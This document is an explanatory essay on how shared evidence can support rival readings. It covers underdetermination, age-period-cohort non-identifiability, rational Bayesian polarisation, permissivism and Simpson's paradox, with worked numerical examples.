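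Some scholars argue that evidence never determines a theory, so social or political factors must explain why scientists agree on one anyway. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) calls this the gap argument and considers its premise little more than speculation. Laudan adds that the logical relation between a theory and its evidence doesn't show what caused someone to accept the theory. Similarly, if a chart permits two readings, that alone is no evidence that people chose either one for political reasons.

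### Rivals that fit equally well

Many cases in which the same data fit rival theories turn out to be temporary. Any record of where the planets appear in the sky that supports Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, also supports Ptolemy, who put the Earth there. Laudan points out that this tie lasts only while astronomers have no other kind of evidence. Cosmologists were in a similar position in the 1950s. The Steady State theory held that the universe expands but always looks much the same, while the Big Bang theory held that it has evolved from an early beginning. In *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025) describe how observations in the 1960s ended the dispute. Astronomers found faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to what theorists had predicted. They also found more helium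 than stars could have made, and evidence that the number of radio sources had changed over cosmic time.

Philosophers often use an example from Bas van Fraassen to show that two theories can differ in a way no observation could ever settle. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws make exactly the same predictions if it is drifting at a constant speed in some direction. The tie is real but rather trivial. Acuña replies in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* that the speed of the whole universe plays no part in any prediction, and that physicists have since restated Newton's theory without it. Norton argues more generally that if someone can prove in a short article that two theories always agree about what people will observe, the two may be the same theory in different words.

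In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave two further reasons for doubting that ties are permanent. What scientists can observe depends on their instruments, and what a theory predicts depends on auxiliary assumptions. Instruments and assumptions both change, so two theories that make the same predictions today may not do so later. Evidence can also support a theory without being one of its predictions. If a theory follows from a more general one, evidence for the general theory also supports the specific one, and a rival with the same predictions may lack that support.

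So we shouldn't presume that a tie is permanent, but some ties may be. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a family of theories differ only in the mass they give to some particle, and another theory sets that mass to exactly zero. If the predictions for a very small mass come arbitrarily close to those for zero, better instruments can rule out smaller and smaller masses, but no measurement of finite precision could establish that the mass is zero, even though the theories make different predictions.

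The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks the search for permanent ties between theories is a distraction. He worries more about transient ties, which keep recurring between accepted theories and ones nobody has thought of yet. When Aristotle's physics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton. The evidence available to Descartes's followers, and then to Newton's, likewise supported theories that no one had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that today's best theories probably also have unconceived rivals that the present evidence supports equally well.

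Philip Kitcher's response to merely possible rivals was "give us a rival explanation", so that scientists could judge how serious it was. That is sound advice about which theory to use, but it doesn't answer Stanford's claim that scientists have repeatedly been unable to supply the rival when they needed it. Stanford's argument is a reason to be less confident in fundamental theories, but not to favour any particular alternative. It has less force when all the serious explanations are already under discussion, as they often are when people argue about a chart.

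Nelson Goodman gave the limiting case. He defined a thing as "grue" if people first examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses differ about every emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, the data behind any trend also fit the hypothesis that the trend will reverse next year. Philosophers still argue about exactly why such hypotheses deserve less belief. But as Laudan points out, the evidence does not support everything equally, since green emeralds count against the claim that all emeralds are red.

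### Age, period and cohort

In one common problem in social statistics, theories that people actually hold tie exactly in how well they fit the data. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* introduces the problem with the finding that, in January 2020, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to want the government to do more to solve problems. Young people's views might be a lasting trait of their generation, or might change with age.

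Researchers distinguish three influences. An age effect comes with growing older. A period effect comes from what is happening in the year of the survey. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. In the simplest model, each has a constant slope:

score = constant + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort,

where period is the year of the survey and cohort is the year of birth. The trouble is that cohort = period − age. Choose any number k, add it to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope. The predicted score changes by

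k × age − k × period + k × cohort = k × (age − period + cohort),

and the bracket is always zero. So every prediction stays the same, whatever k is.

Suppose that according to one theory, everyone's score rises by one point a year because of changes in society (α = 0, π = 1, γ = 0). With k = 1, this becomes a theory in which scores rise by one point with each year of age and one point with each later year of birth, while the survey year has no effect (α = 1, π = 0, γ = 1). If the average score was 50 in 2000, the theories predict:

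| Survey year | Age | Born | Society changes: 50 + (year − 2000) | Age and birth matter: 50 + age + (birth year − 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 1980 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 20 − 20 = 50 |
| 2000 | 60 | 1940 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 60 − 60 = 50 |
| 2020 | 20 | 2000 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 20 + 0 = 70 |
| 2020 | 40 | 1980 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 |

Any chart of these scores would look the same under both theories, although the two differ on whether growing older raises anyone's score. The second theory may seem contrived, because the benefit of being older must exactly cancel the disadvantage of being born earlier. That may be a good reason to doubt it, but it is a judgement based on plausibility, not on the scores.

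The three slopes are non-identifiable. Different values predict the same data, so no amount of data of this kind could determine them. In a single survey, older people were also born earlier, so age and cohort effects are mixed together. Following the same people over time keeps each person's cohort constant, but their age rises with the calendar year, so age and period effects are mixed instead. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the psychologist Julia Rohrer points out that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

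The data do fix some combinations of the slopes. Adding k to one slope and subtracting it from another leaves their sum unchanged, so researchers can estimate α + π and π + γ. In the LIFE Newsletter (2025), Rohrer simulates data with slopes of 0.4 for age, −0.3 for period and 0.5 for cohort. If you plot the scores against age and join the points for people born in the same year, the lines rise by 0.1 a year (0.4 − 0.3). If you join the points from the same survey year, the lines fall by 0.1 a year (0.4 − 0.5). Two people could draw these charts from the same spreadsheet and argue about whether scores rise or fall with age, though neither chart shows the true age effect of 0.4.

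Bends in the data are easier to attribute than straight-line trends. If scores jump in 2008 for people of every age, ageing can't explain it, because people born in different years would have had to reach the same age at the same time. This reasoning works only if the effects of age, birth year and calendar year do not interact, for example if a recession does not affect the young more than the old. Even then, the data show only how each effect departs from a straight line, and the slope of that line is still unknown.

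Some statistical models produce one slope for each effect by adding an assumption, and users who don't notice it may think the problem is solved. According to Rohrer, the popular hierarchical age-period-cohort model typically produces no straight-line cohort trend because of the way it minimises unexplained variation. A researcher who did not know this might report that generations hardly differ.

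In *Beyond age and generations*, Roemer, Bonner and colleagues (2025) analysed personality data collected from more than two million people between 2003 and 2022. Setting one of the three effects (age, period or cohort) to zero, a common assumption in personality research, could change the results dramatically, especially for differences between generations. Assuming only the direction in which personality changes with age, they found that extraversion had fallen from one cohort to the next but had risen over the period.

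A long-running German survey has prompted a similar dispute. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises psychologists for treating changes over time as ageing, and concludes that the data show generational and historical change instead. The criticism is right that following people over time mixes the effects of age and period. But for the same reason, the survey cannot by itself show that the change was historical and not due to ageing, so both conclusions need an assumption from outside the data.

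### Narrowing the choice

As Laudan and Leplin would expect, evidence from elsewhere can help even though more of the same data cannot. One approach is to measure the causes that age, period and cohort stand for. Suppose that the year of a survey affects life satisfaction only through unemployment, national income and how positive the news is. A researcher who measured all three could estimate the period effect, then use the known sums to work out the other two effects. But if the year also matters in some way the researcher did not measure, the estimates will be wrong.

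Researchers who cannot justify an exact value for any slope may still be able to justify a range. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) shows how a range for one slope limits the other two. Suppose the data give α + π = 3 and π + γ = −2. If researchers have good reason to think the age slope is between 0 and 2, the period slope must be between 1 and 3, and the cohort slope between −5 and −3. Scores must then be lower for people born later, even though the researchers assumed nothing about birth years.

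They applied this to prostate cancer diagnoses in nine parts of the United States from 1973 to 2013. In the units of their model, the age and period slopes added up to 7.344, and the period and cohort slopes to 1.473. They then assumed that risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85, because exposure to harmful substances builds up and cells get worse at repairing themselves. The data had already fixed the bends in the age curve, so they could calculate that the age slope had to be at least 8.104 to keep the curve from falling anywhere in that range. The period slope therefore had to be negative and the cohort slope positive, so later-born men were more likely to receive a diagnosis.

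Someone who assumed no cohort trend would have got a period slope of +1.473 from the same figures, and concluded that diagnoses were rising over time for reasons unrelated to age. The assumption about ageing has better support, but it can also be challenged, because it rests on how the disease develops, whereas the data record diagnoses. If doctors test very old men less often, diagnoses could fall with age even while the disease becomes more common.

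In Fosse and Winship's other example, homicide arrests among American men from 1980 to 2012, the age and period slopes added up to −3.200, so the data alone rule out any theory in which both are positive. They then assumed that arrests rise with age until the early twenties and fall afterwards, a pattern that criminologists have good reason to expect. This put the cohort slope between −1.453 and 1.427, which leaves open whether later generations were more or less violent. They also assumed that the period effect did not fall steadily between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, when many researchers think crack cocaine increased violence. The cohort slope then had to be negative, between about −1.5 and −0.7. The claim that later generations were less violent depends on this assumption about roughly ten years. The arrest figures cannot test it, because slopes that violate it fit them equally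 well. Testing it would require other evidence, such as research on how the crack trade affected violence.

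## How one fact can move two people in opposite directions

When two theories fit the data equally well, the data give no one a reason to switch from one to the other. In other disputes, the same fact gives two people reason to revise their views in opposite directions. They must disagree about something other than the fact, and philosophers and psychologists have worked out fairly precisely what it must be.

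### Background beliefs

Longino (1979), in *Evidence and Hypothesis*, argues that background assumptions determine which hypothesis a fact supports. Under different assumptions, the same fact may support a rival hypothesis or none. She compares these assumptions to the oxygen around a match. People say that striking the match caused the flame and rarely mention the oxygen, but the match would not have lit without it.

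In one of her examples, two men walk into a house and see a grey hat on the bannister. One concludes from its shade that Jones is at home, because he believes that only Jones owns a hat in that shade. The other concludes from the way it was thrown that Smith is at home, because he believes that only Smith throws his hat on the bannister like that.

Longino thinks Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier differed in this way over oxygen. Priestley heated mercury in air until it formed a powder, then focused sunlight on the powder, which turned back into mercury and gave off a gas. Things burned faster and more brightly in this gas, mice were livelier in it, and Priestley felt slightly high when he breathed it. He believed in phlogiston, so he gave most weight to the burning. In his theory, air that had lost its phlogiston would absorb more of it from a burning object, so he called the gas "dephlogisticated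 air". Lavoisier believed that heated metals combine with part of the atmosphere. He gave most weight to the gas coming out of the powder as the metal re-formed, and to its not behaving like ordinary air. He concluded that it was a new gas and one component of the air. He first worked this out from Priestley's own description of the experiment, and Longino counts that against Kuhn's view that the two men saw different things.

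Longino accepts that this leads to a regress, since evidence for a background belief counts as evidence only given further background beliefs. She argues that science can still be rational because people can state their background beliefs and let others criticise them. How much the regress matters in practice depends on whether two people ever reach a belief they share.

### Good's crows

Seeing a black crow can be evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black, though most people would say the sighting slightly supports it. The statistician I. J. Good described such a case in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967). In his example, we know that we live in one of two worlds, and someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in ours.

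| | All-black world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of picking a black crow | 100 / 1,000,100 ≈ 0.0001 | 1,000 / 1,001,001 ≈ 0.001 |

The bird turns out to be a black crow. That is about ten times more probable in the mixed world, where not all crows are black. Someone who began with even odds should now be only about 9% confident that all crows are black.

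How the bird was picked determines which world the evidence favours. Suppose someone had picked at random from the crows alone and then looked at the colour. The bird would certainly be black in the all-black world, and would be black with probability 1,000/1,001 in the mixed one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.001 in favour of the all-black world, which raises a 50% credence in that world to 50.02%. Good separates these two effects. Picking a crow from among all the birds is strong evidence for the mixed world, where crows are ten times as common, while finding that the crow is black is very weak evidence for the all-black world. So two people could agree that the bird was a black crow and still move in opposite directions if they disagree about how it was picked.

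Good was arguing against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had tried to define confirmation by the logical form of sentences alone. Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had changed the evidence, which now included everything we know about the two worlds. Hempel thought that the sentence "this is a crow and it is black", taken by itself, undeniably supports the hypothesis. He was right that Good had added information, but the principle then holds only for someone who knows nothing else about crows or how people find them, and nobody reads a chart with so little background knowledge. Longino adds that scientists' evidence about electrons is things like tracks in cloud chambers. No rule of logic connects a sentence about tracks with one about electrons, so a scientist also needs a belief about what makes the tracks.

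### Two readers of one announcement

Disagreements about a source work in much the same way. Suppose a water company announces that it found no lead in a town's water. Carla and David each begin with a 50% credence that the water is safe. Carla thinks the company publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. David thinks it seldom announces anything until people complain, and that people usually complain for a reason. With invented figures for how likely the announcement is in each case, Bayes' rule gives:

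| | Chance of announcement if water is safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| David | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |

Carla and David both took the announcement into account and did the arithmetic correctly. David isn't clinging to an earlier opinion, since he started with the same one as Carla.

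They disagree about the company's habits, and they can check these in other towns where independent laboratories have established whether the water was safe. Suppose the company made its announcement in eight out of ten towns with safe water. That record is much more probable on Carla's figure of 0.8 than on David's figure of 0.3:

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 209.

Suppose the company also made the announcement in six out of ten towns with unsafe water. That result is about 46 times more probable on David's figure of 0.6 than on Carla's figure of 0.2. Carla was right about the safe towns and David about the unsafe ones. If they both adopt 0.8 for safe towns and 0.6 for unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.33 and both should have a credence of 57% that the water is safe. The announcement is very weak evidence, because the company usually makes it either way.

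This check also depends on assumptions, as Longino would point out. The laboratories must have been right, and the company must behave in this town as it did in the others. If the laboratories tested only places where residents had complained, their results may not represent the rest. But Carla and David need only assumptions that they both accept, and people who disagree about a company may well trust the same laboratory.

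### When it is rational to move apart

Belief polarisation happens when two people's beliefs move further apart after they see the same evidence. Psychologists have often treated it as an error, especially since a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty grew further apart after reading the same two studies. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when it would be an error. They set a stricter test than the case of Carla and David, because they assumed that both people agree on how probable the evidence is in every possible situation and can disagree only about how probable each situation is.

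If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, two such people have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if another factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis, and they disagree about that factor. Suppose two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other thinks Jones is playing White and concludes that Jones is stronger.

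Jern and colleagues also give a medical example. A patient has one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. The doctors run it twice. One result is L1 and the other is Y1.

| Disease | Doctor A before | Doctor B before | Chance of these two results | Doctor A after | Doctor B after |
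|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | 40% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 9% | 76% |
| L2 | 30% | 25% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 8% | 7% |
| Y2 | 25% | 30% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 7% | 8% |
| Y1 | 40% | 5% | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 76% | 9% |

Doctor A was 65% confident at first that the disease was in class Y and ends up 82% confident. Doctor B's confidence falls from 35% to 18%. The two results cannot both be right, and together they make L2 and Y2 unlikely. That leaves L1 and Y1, and Doctor A already thought Y1 eight times as likely as L1. A doctor may therefore discount a surprising result and then become more confident in the belief that made it surprising. This follows from Bayes' rule, even though it looks circular, provided that the doctor doesn't discard the surprising result altogether.

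Polarisation does not require carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random for the three simplest structures that allow polarisation, between 5% and 12% of the trials produced it. The same structures also allow two people's beliefs to move towards each other, which most psychologists had regarded as reasonable.

They then tested whether 417 people recruited online reason like this. Each participant saw a chart of how common the four diseases were among earlier patients with the same symptoms and said which class was more likely. They then saw two conflicting results and answered again. For the polarisation group, the results named the more common disease in the favoured class and the rarer one in the other, so participants should have become more certain. For the moderation group, this was reversed, so participants should have become less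 certain. The control group learned only that one result indicated each class, so their answers should not have changed.

Among participants who were also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of the polarisation group became more certain, against 22% of the control group. In the moderation group, 63% became less certain, against 39% of the control group. So the chart affected how people read the conflicting results, and in the right direction. But many people did not respond as Bayes' rule requires. Without the extra question, the most common response in the polarisation group was to become less certain. The experiment shows that some people can polarise for good reasons when a chart supplies those reasons, but it can't show that people who argue about the death penalty have such reasons.

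Some polarisation is irrational whatever people believed beforehand. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. No background beliefs could justify this, because a result can support a hypothesis only if some other result would have counted against it.

### Whether more evidence brings people together

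Shared evidence can even divide people who start by agreeing. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that it rained in Lima yesterday, another thinks there is a 90% chance, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. Both people give a 50% chance to the claim that either it rained and the coin will land heads, or it stayed dry and the coin will land tails. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if it rained, so the first person now gives it 10% and the second 90%, a gap of 80 points. If it lands tails, the claim is true only if it stayed dry, so the first gives it 90% and the second 10%.

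They would agree again if they looked up the weather in Lima, and many statisticians have hoped that enough evidence always has this effect. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that supports this hope under certain conditions. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities, and measure the distance between them by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. The theorem has two conditions:

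1. P and Q learn from the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every event they have probabilities for.
2. P gives zero probability to everything to which Q gives zero probability. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity.

It follows that P gives a probability of 1 to the distance between them shrinking to zero.

The agreement covers only what the stream of evidence will eventually settle, such as the outcomes of future observations. Two researchers could agree on every future survey score and still disagree about the effect of ageing, if the scores cannot identify that effect. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement will take, and it concerns what is expected under P, which may not be what happens.

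A coin example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose P thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is fair and a 50% chance that it lands heads 70% of the time. Q is certain that it is fair, so Q gives zero probability to the proportion of heads settling at 70%. P gives this a probability of 50%, so the condition fails. A fair coin can produce any finite series of tosses, so no such series would contradict Q. If the coin is biased, P will become almost certain that the proportion will settle at 70%, while Q will still give this zero probability.

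Nielsen and Stewart prove that whenever P and Q share evidence in the way described, P must expect either full agreement or a distance that grows to its maximum of 1. With this coin, P gives each of these two outcomes a probability of 50%. Q is certain that they will agree, because P has not ruled out anything that Q thinks possible.

They see no reason why rationality should require the second condition, so they conclude that rational people need not converge even with unlimited evidence. Q should have given some probability to a biased coin, but the same advice doesn't work in general. When there are uncountably many possibilities, as with endless series of tosses, anyone has to give some of them zero probability. Nor does the advice help with a theory that nobody has thought of. Still, the law describes what can happen, not what usually happens. In most disputes about a chart, both sides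 can give every serious explanation some probability, and the evidence runs out long before any limit.

### How far apart shared evidence can drive people

In the examples from Jern and colleagues, people polarise over one question because they disagree about another. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that people can polarise over every question at once. Suppose Lee and Hana are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration, but Lee leans liberal on both issues and Hana leans conservative on both. They then learn that either liberal policies are best on both issues or conservative policies are.

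| | Liberal on both | One of each | Conservative on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee before | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Hana before | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Lee after | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hana after | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Lee's credence that a liberal economic policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and Hana's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Their credences about immigration shift in the same way. The fact they learned favours neither side, but it rules out the mixed answers, which had kept both of them closer to the middle.

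This kind of polarisation can last however much evidence people see, but only if the evidence can never distinguish the truth from at least one alternative. If the evidence can distinguish the truth from every alternative, people who started by giving every possibility some probability will all come to believe the truth. When there are two issues with two options each, essentially the only information that can produce lasting polarisation on both is which answer on one issue goes with which answer on the other.

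Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proved in 2013 that on a single scale, such as a tax rate, no piece of evidence can shift all of one person's beliefs downwards and all of another's upwards if they agree on how probable the evidence is at each point. Danenberg proves that with several issues, people cannot diverge in this way across every combination of answers either. For instance, Lee's confidence that conservative policies are best on both issues also rises, from 1/8 to 1/4. Surveys that ask about one issue at a time would miss this change.

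It is unclear whether American politics works like this. Danenberg does not explain how people would learn that the right answers go together. Learning that most voters hold matching opinions on two issues is not the same as learning that the best policies match.

### Polarisation that people can see coming

People in these models can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the coin example, both people know they will soon disagree, but neither knows whether their own credence will rise or fall. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that this is a serious gap, because real people can often tell which way their beliefs will move.

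Standard Bayesian models imply a rule that philosophers call Reflection:

credence now = expected credence later.

Carla follows this rule. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will announce that the water is safe. Her credence would rise to 80% if it did and fall to 20% if it didn't, and these average to the 50% she started with. If the average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her credence.

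Dorst's main example of someone who could not obey the rule is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion on whether philosophers can separate truths that depend only on the meanings of words from truths that depend on the world. Most students at Oxford thought this was possible, and most at Harvard thought it wasn't. Once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could predict that he would come to agree with the students there, even though his choice of university was no evidence on the question. People who move to a liberal city or a conservative town can make similar predictions about their politics.

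Dorst finds it hard to accept that such beliefs are irrational, because our own political beliefs are as predictable as anyone's, and it makes little sense to hold a belief while thinking it irrational. Dorst proposes instead that evidence is sometimes ambiguous, so a rational person can be unsure how to respond to it. Standard models leave this out because they assume that rational people always know what their evidence supports.

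Word puzzles show how ambiguity could cause a drift. Someone shows you a few letters with gaps, and you think there is a 50% chance that they can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer. If you don't, perhaps there is none, or perhaps you missed it. To put invented numbers on this, suppose you find half the words that exist. You then have a 25% chance of finding one and becoming certain. Otherwise you are unsure what your failure means, and lower your credence only to 45%. The average is

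0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45% ≈ 59%,

which is higher than the 50% you started with. Over many puzzles, you can predict that you will come to think most of them have solutions, though at the start you thought only half did. Dorst proves that every step in such a series can be one that you expect to make your beliefs more accurate. Dorst thinks that political arguments can work in the same way, because people more easily find the flaws in arguments they already doubt.

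This argument has a good reply, at least for the puzzles. If you know that you find half the words that exist, by Bayes' rule you should lower your credence to 33% when you find nothing. Your average credence after looking is then 50%, and the drift disappears. If error is the squared difference between your credence and the truth, your expected error is 0.25 if you never look at the puzzle, 0.177 if you look and stop at 45%, and 0.167 if you lower your credence to 33%. Looking makes you more accurate in both cases, but stopping at 45% is rational only if you couldn't have known to go further. Dorst can answer that people seldom know how often they miss things, especially in politics. But someone who can predict the drift has learned something about this and could start to correct for it.

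A defender of the standard models can also point out that they allow some predictable movement. You could have a credence of 50% and be 90% sure that it will rise to 55%, as long as you also think there is a 10% chance that it will fall to 5%. Danenberg similarly finds that two people can both think it very likely that they will polarise, but only if the expected movement is small. This does not cover Cohen's case, because someone with a credence of 50% who obeys Reflection can't think there is more than about a 56% chance of reaching 90%. A higher chance would push their expected future credence above 50%. So Dorst is right that standard models can't justify large changes of mind that people confidently predict. But such changes may not be justified, and Cohen may have been right to find his own case disturbing.

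### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Carla and David may have learned different things about the company over the years, so their total evidence may differ. A harder question is whether two people with the same total evidence could reasonably have different credences. Some philosophers defend uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational credence in any claim. Permissivists think that it sometimes permits several.

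In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued against permissivism by imagining a pill. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits you to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. You could study the evidence, or take a pill that gives you one of these beliefs at random. Either way you would end up with a belief the evidence permits, so it is hard to see what you would gain by studying. Yet nobody would rely on the pill to find out whether the defendant did it.

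Miriam Schoenfield, a permissivist, replied that people reason by different standards, for instance in how much weight they give to simplicity. In her view, you think your own standards are a good guide to the truth, so you have a reason to study the evidence by them rather than take the pill, which might leave you with a belief that conflicts with them. It is less clear why you should trust your own standards over someone else's if you also think both are equally rational.

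Defenders of uniqueness also have a problem, because they must say what the one rational credence is. People can use Bayes' rule to update their credences, but not to choose their starting ones. If they start by giving every possibility the same probability, their credences depend on how they list the possibilities. The credence that the water is safe would be 50% if the options are safe and unsafe, but 33% if they are safe, slightly contaminated and badly contaminated. Nielsen and Stewart add that guaranteeing eventual agreement would require ruling out a great many starting points, and they see no good grounds for doing so.

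Permissivism allows people different starting odds, but we can still criticise those odds, because Bayes' rule lets us work them out from what someone believes after seeing the evidence. In the ten towns with unsafe water, the company's record was 46 times as probable on David's figure as on Carla's. If Carla still thinks her figure is at least as likely as his, she must have started with odds of at least 46 to 1 in its favour, and David can ask her what made her so sure.

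## Causal readings: when a table points both ways

Carla and David read the same announcement differently because they held different beliefs about the company that made it. People who argue over a table of results often hold different beliefs about what caused what, and those beliefs can determine whether a treatment seems to help or harm.

### Kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and keyhole surgery, which removes the stones through a small incision, in 83%. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) breaks down the same results by stone size.

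| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and better on large stones, but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole.

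The reversal comes from the number of patients in each row. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery except for very large stones, as Bottou explains in *Confounding*, so 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, against 23% of the keyhole patients. Each overall success rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many patients had each:

open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%

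keyhole surgery: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%.

Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and open surgery got most of them. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (here, the choice of operation) and the outcome. To remove its influence, we can work out how each operation would have done with the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, the rates are:

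open surgery: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%

keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% = 78%.

Only a fairly strong confounder can reverse which operation looks more successful. Nickerson and Brown point out that success rates differed by 16 percentage points between small and large stones, but by only 5 between the operations. If the gap between small and large stones had been less than 5 points, stone size could not have reversed the result.

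A more detailed table is not always better. Bottou notes that the availability of an experienced surgeon could also have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and nobody knows whether accounting for it would reverse the result again. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) gives an imaginary case in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and family income. Someone who just keeps dividing the data has no reason to stop at one answer rather than the other.

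### The same numbers with a different story

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) keeps all the numbers in the kidney stone table but changes the labels. The columns now show whether patients took a drug, and the rows show their blood pressure at the end of the experiment.

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure afterwards | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
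| High blood pressure afterwards | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

In this story, the drug helps people recover by lowering their blood pressure, but it is also slightly toxic. Of the patients who took it, 77% ended up with low blood pressure, against 25% of those who didn't. Comparing patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves out this benefit, so the drug looks harmful in both blood pressure rows. A patient deciding whether to take the drug cares about both effects and should look at the bottom row, which covers all patients together and favours the drug.

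Blood pressure is a mediator here, meaning a factor through which a cause produces some of its effect. With arrows from causes to effects, the two stories are:

- Kidney stones: stone size → operation; stone size → success; operation → success.
- Blood pressure: drug → blood pressure; blood pressure → recovery; drug → recovery.

To find the whole effect of a treatment, researchers should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. The table doesn't show whether the grouping factor is a confounder or a mediator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), either causal structure could produce any data that the other could. Data from more patients would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show whether the grouping factor affects the treatment or the treatment affects the grouping factor. Pearl and colleagues conclude that the choice of table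 depends on a causal assumption that no statistical method could extract from these data.

Their conclusion is right, but an assumption that is missing from a table isn't necessarily doubtful. A kidney stone has its size before anyone chooses an operation, and blood pressure measured at the end can't have influenced who took the drug at the start. Both stories also assume that nothing else confounds the result. If healthier patients had been more willing to take the drug, even the bottom row would be misleading.

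Pearl also uses causation to explain why the reversal seems impossible. If a treatment raises the chance of recovery among both men and women, and doesn't change how many men and women there are, it must raise the chance of recovery overall, because the overall rates with and without treatment are then averages with the same weights. On this account, the table surprises us because we read its percentages as effects of the treatment.

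Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replied that the reversal is just as surprising with marbles. Suppose that in each of two bags, a larger share of the big marbles than of the small ones are red. If someone poured both bags into a box, most people would be surprised to find the reverse, although the marbles' size does not cause their colour. The researchers also asked students about the ratios alone, and only 12% recognised that the ratios in the parts do not determine the ratio in the whole. This is good evidence that poor arithmetic explains some of the surprise, but it doesn't affect the argument about which table a patient should use.

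Charts of real data can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives average scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002 the overall average rose from 501 to 516, but the average for students with any given school grade fell. For example, it fell from 619 to 607 for A+ students and from 434 to 424 for C students. A chart with a line for each grade would show only falling lines. The likely reason is that schools graded more generously, since the share of students with some kind of A rose from 31% to 41%. When the best B students move up to an A−, they lower the average of both the group they leave and the group they join. The falling lines are therefore no evidence that students were getting worse.

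Sometimes both tables are useful, but for different questions. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of recorded cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Someone comparing the risk to a patient of a given age needs the figures by age, while someone comparing the share of all recorded cases that were fatal needs the totals. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate the estimand. People who argue about which country had the deadlier outbreak may have different estimands in mind.

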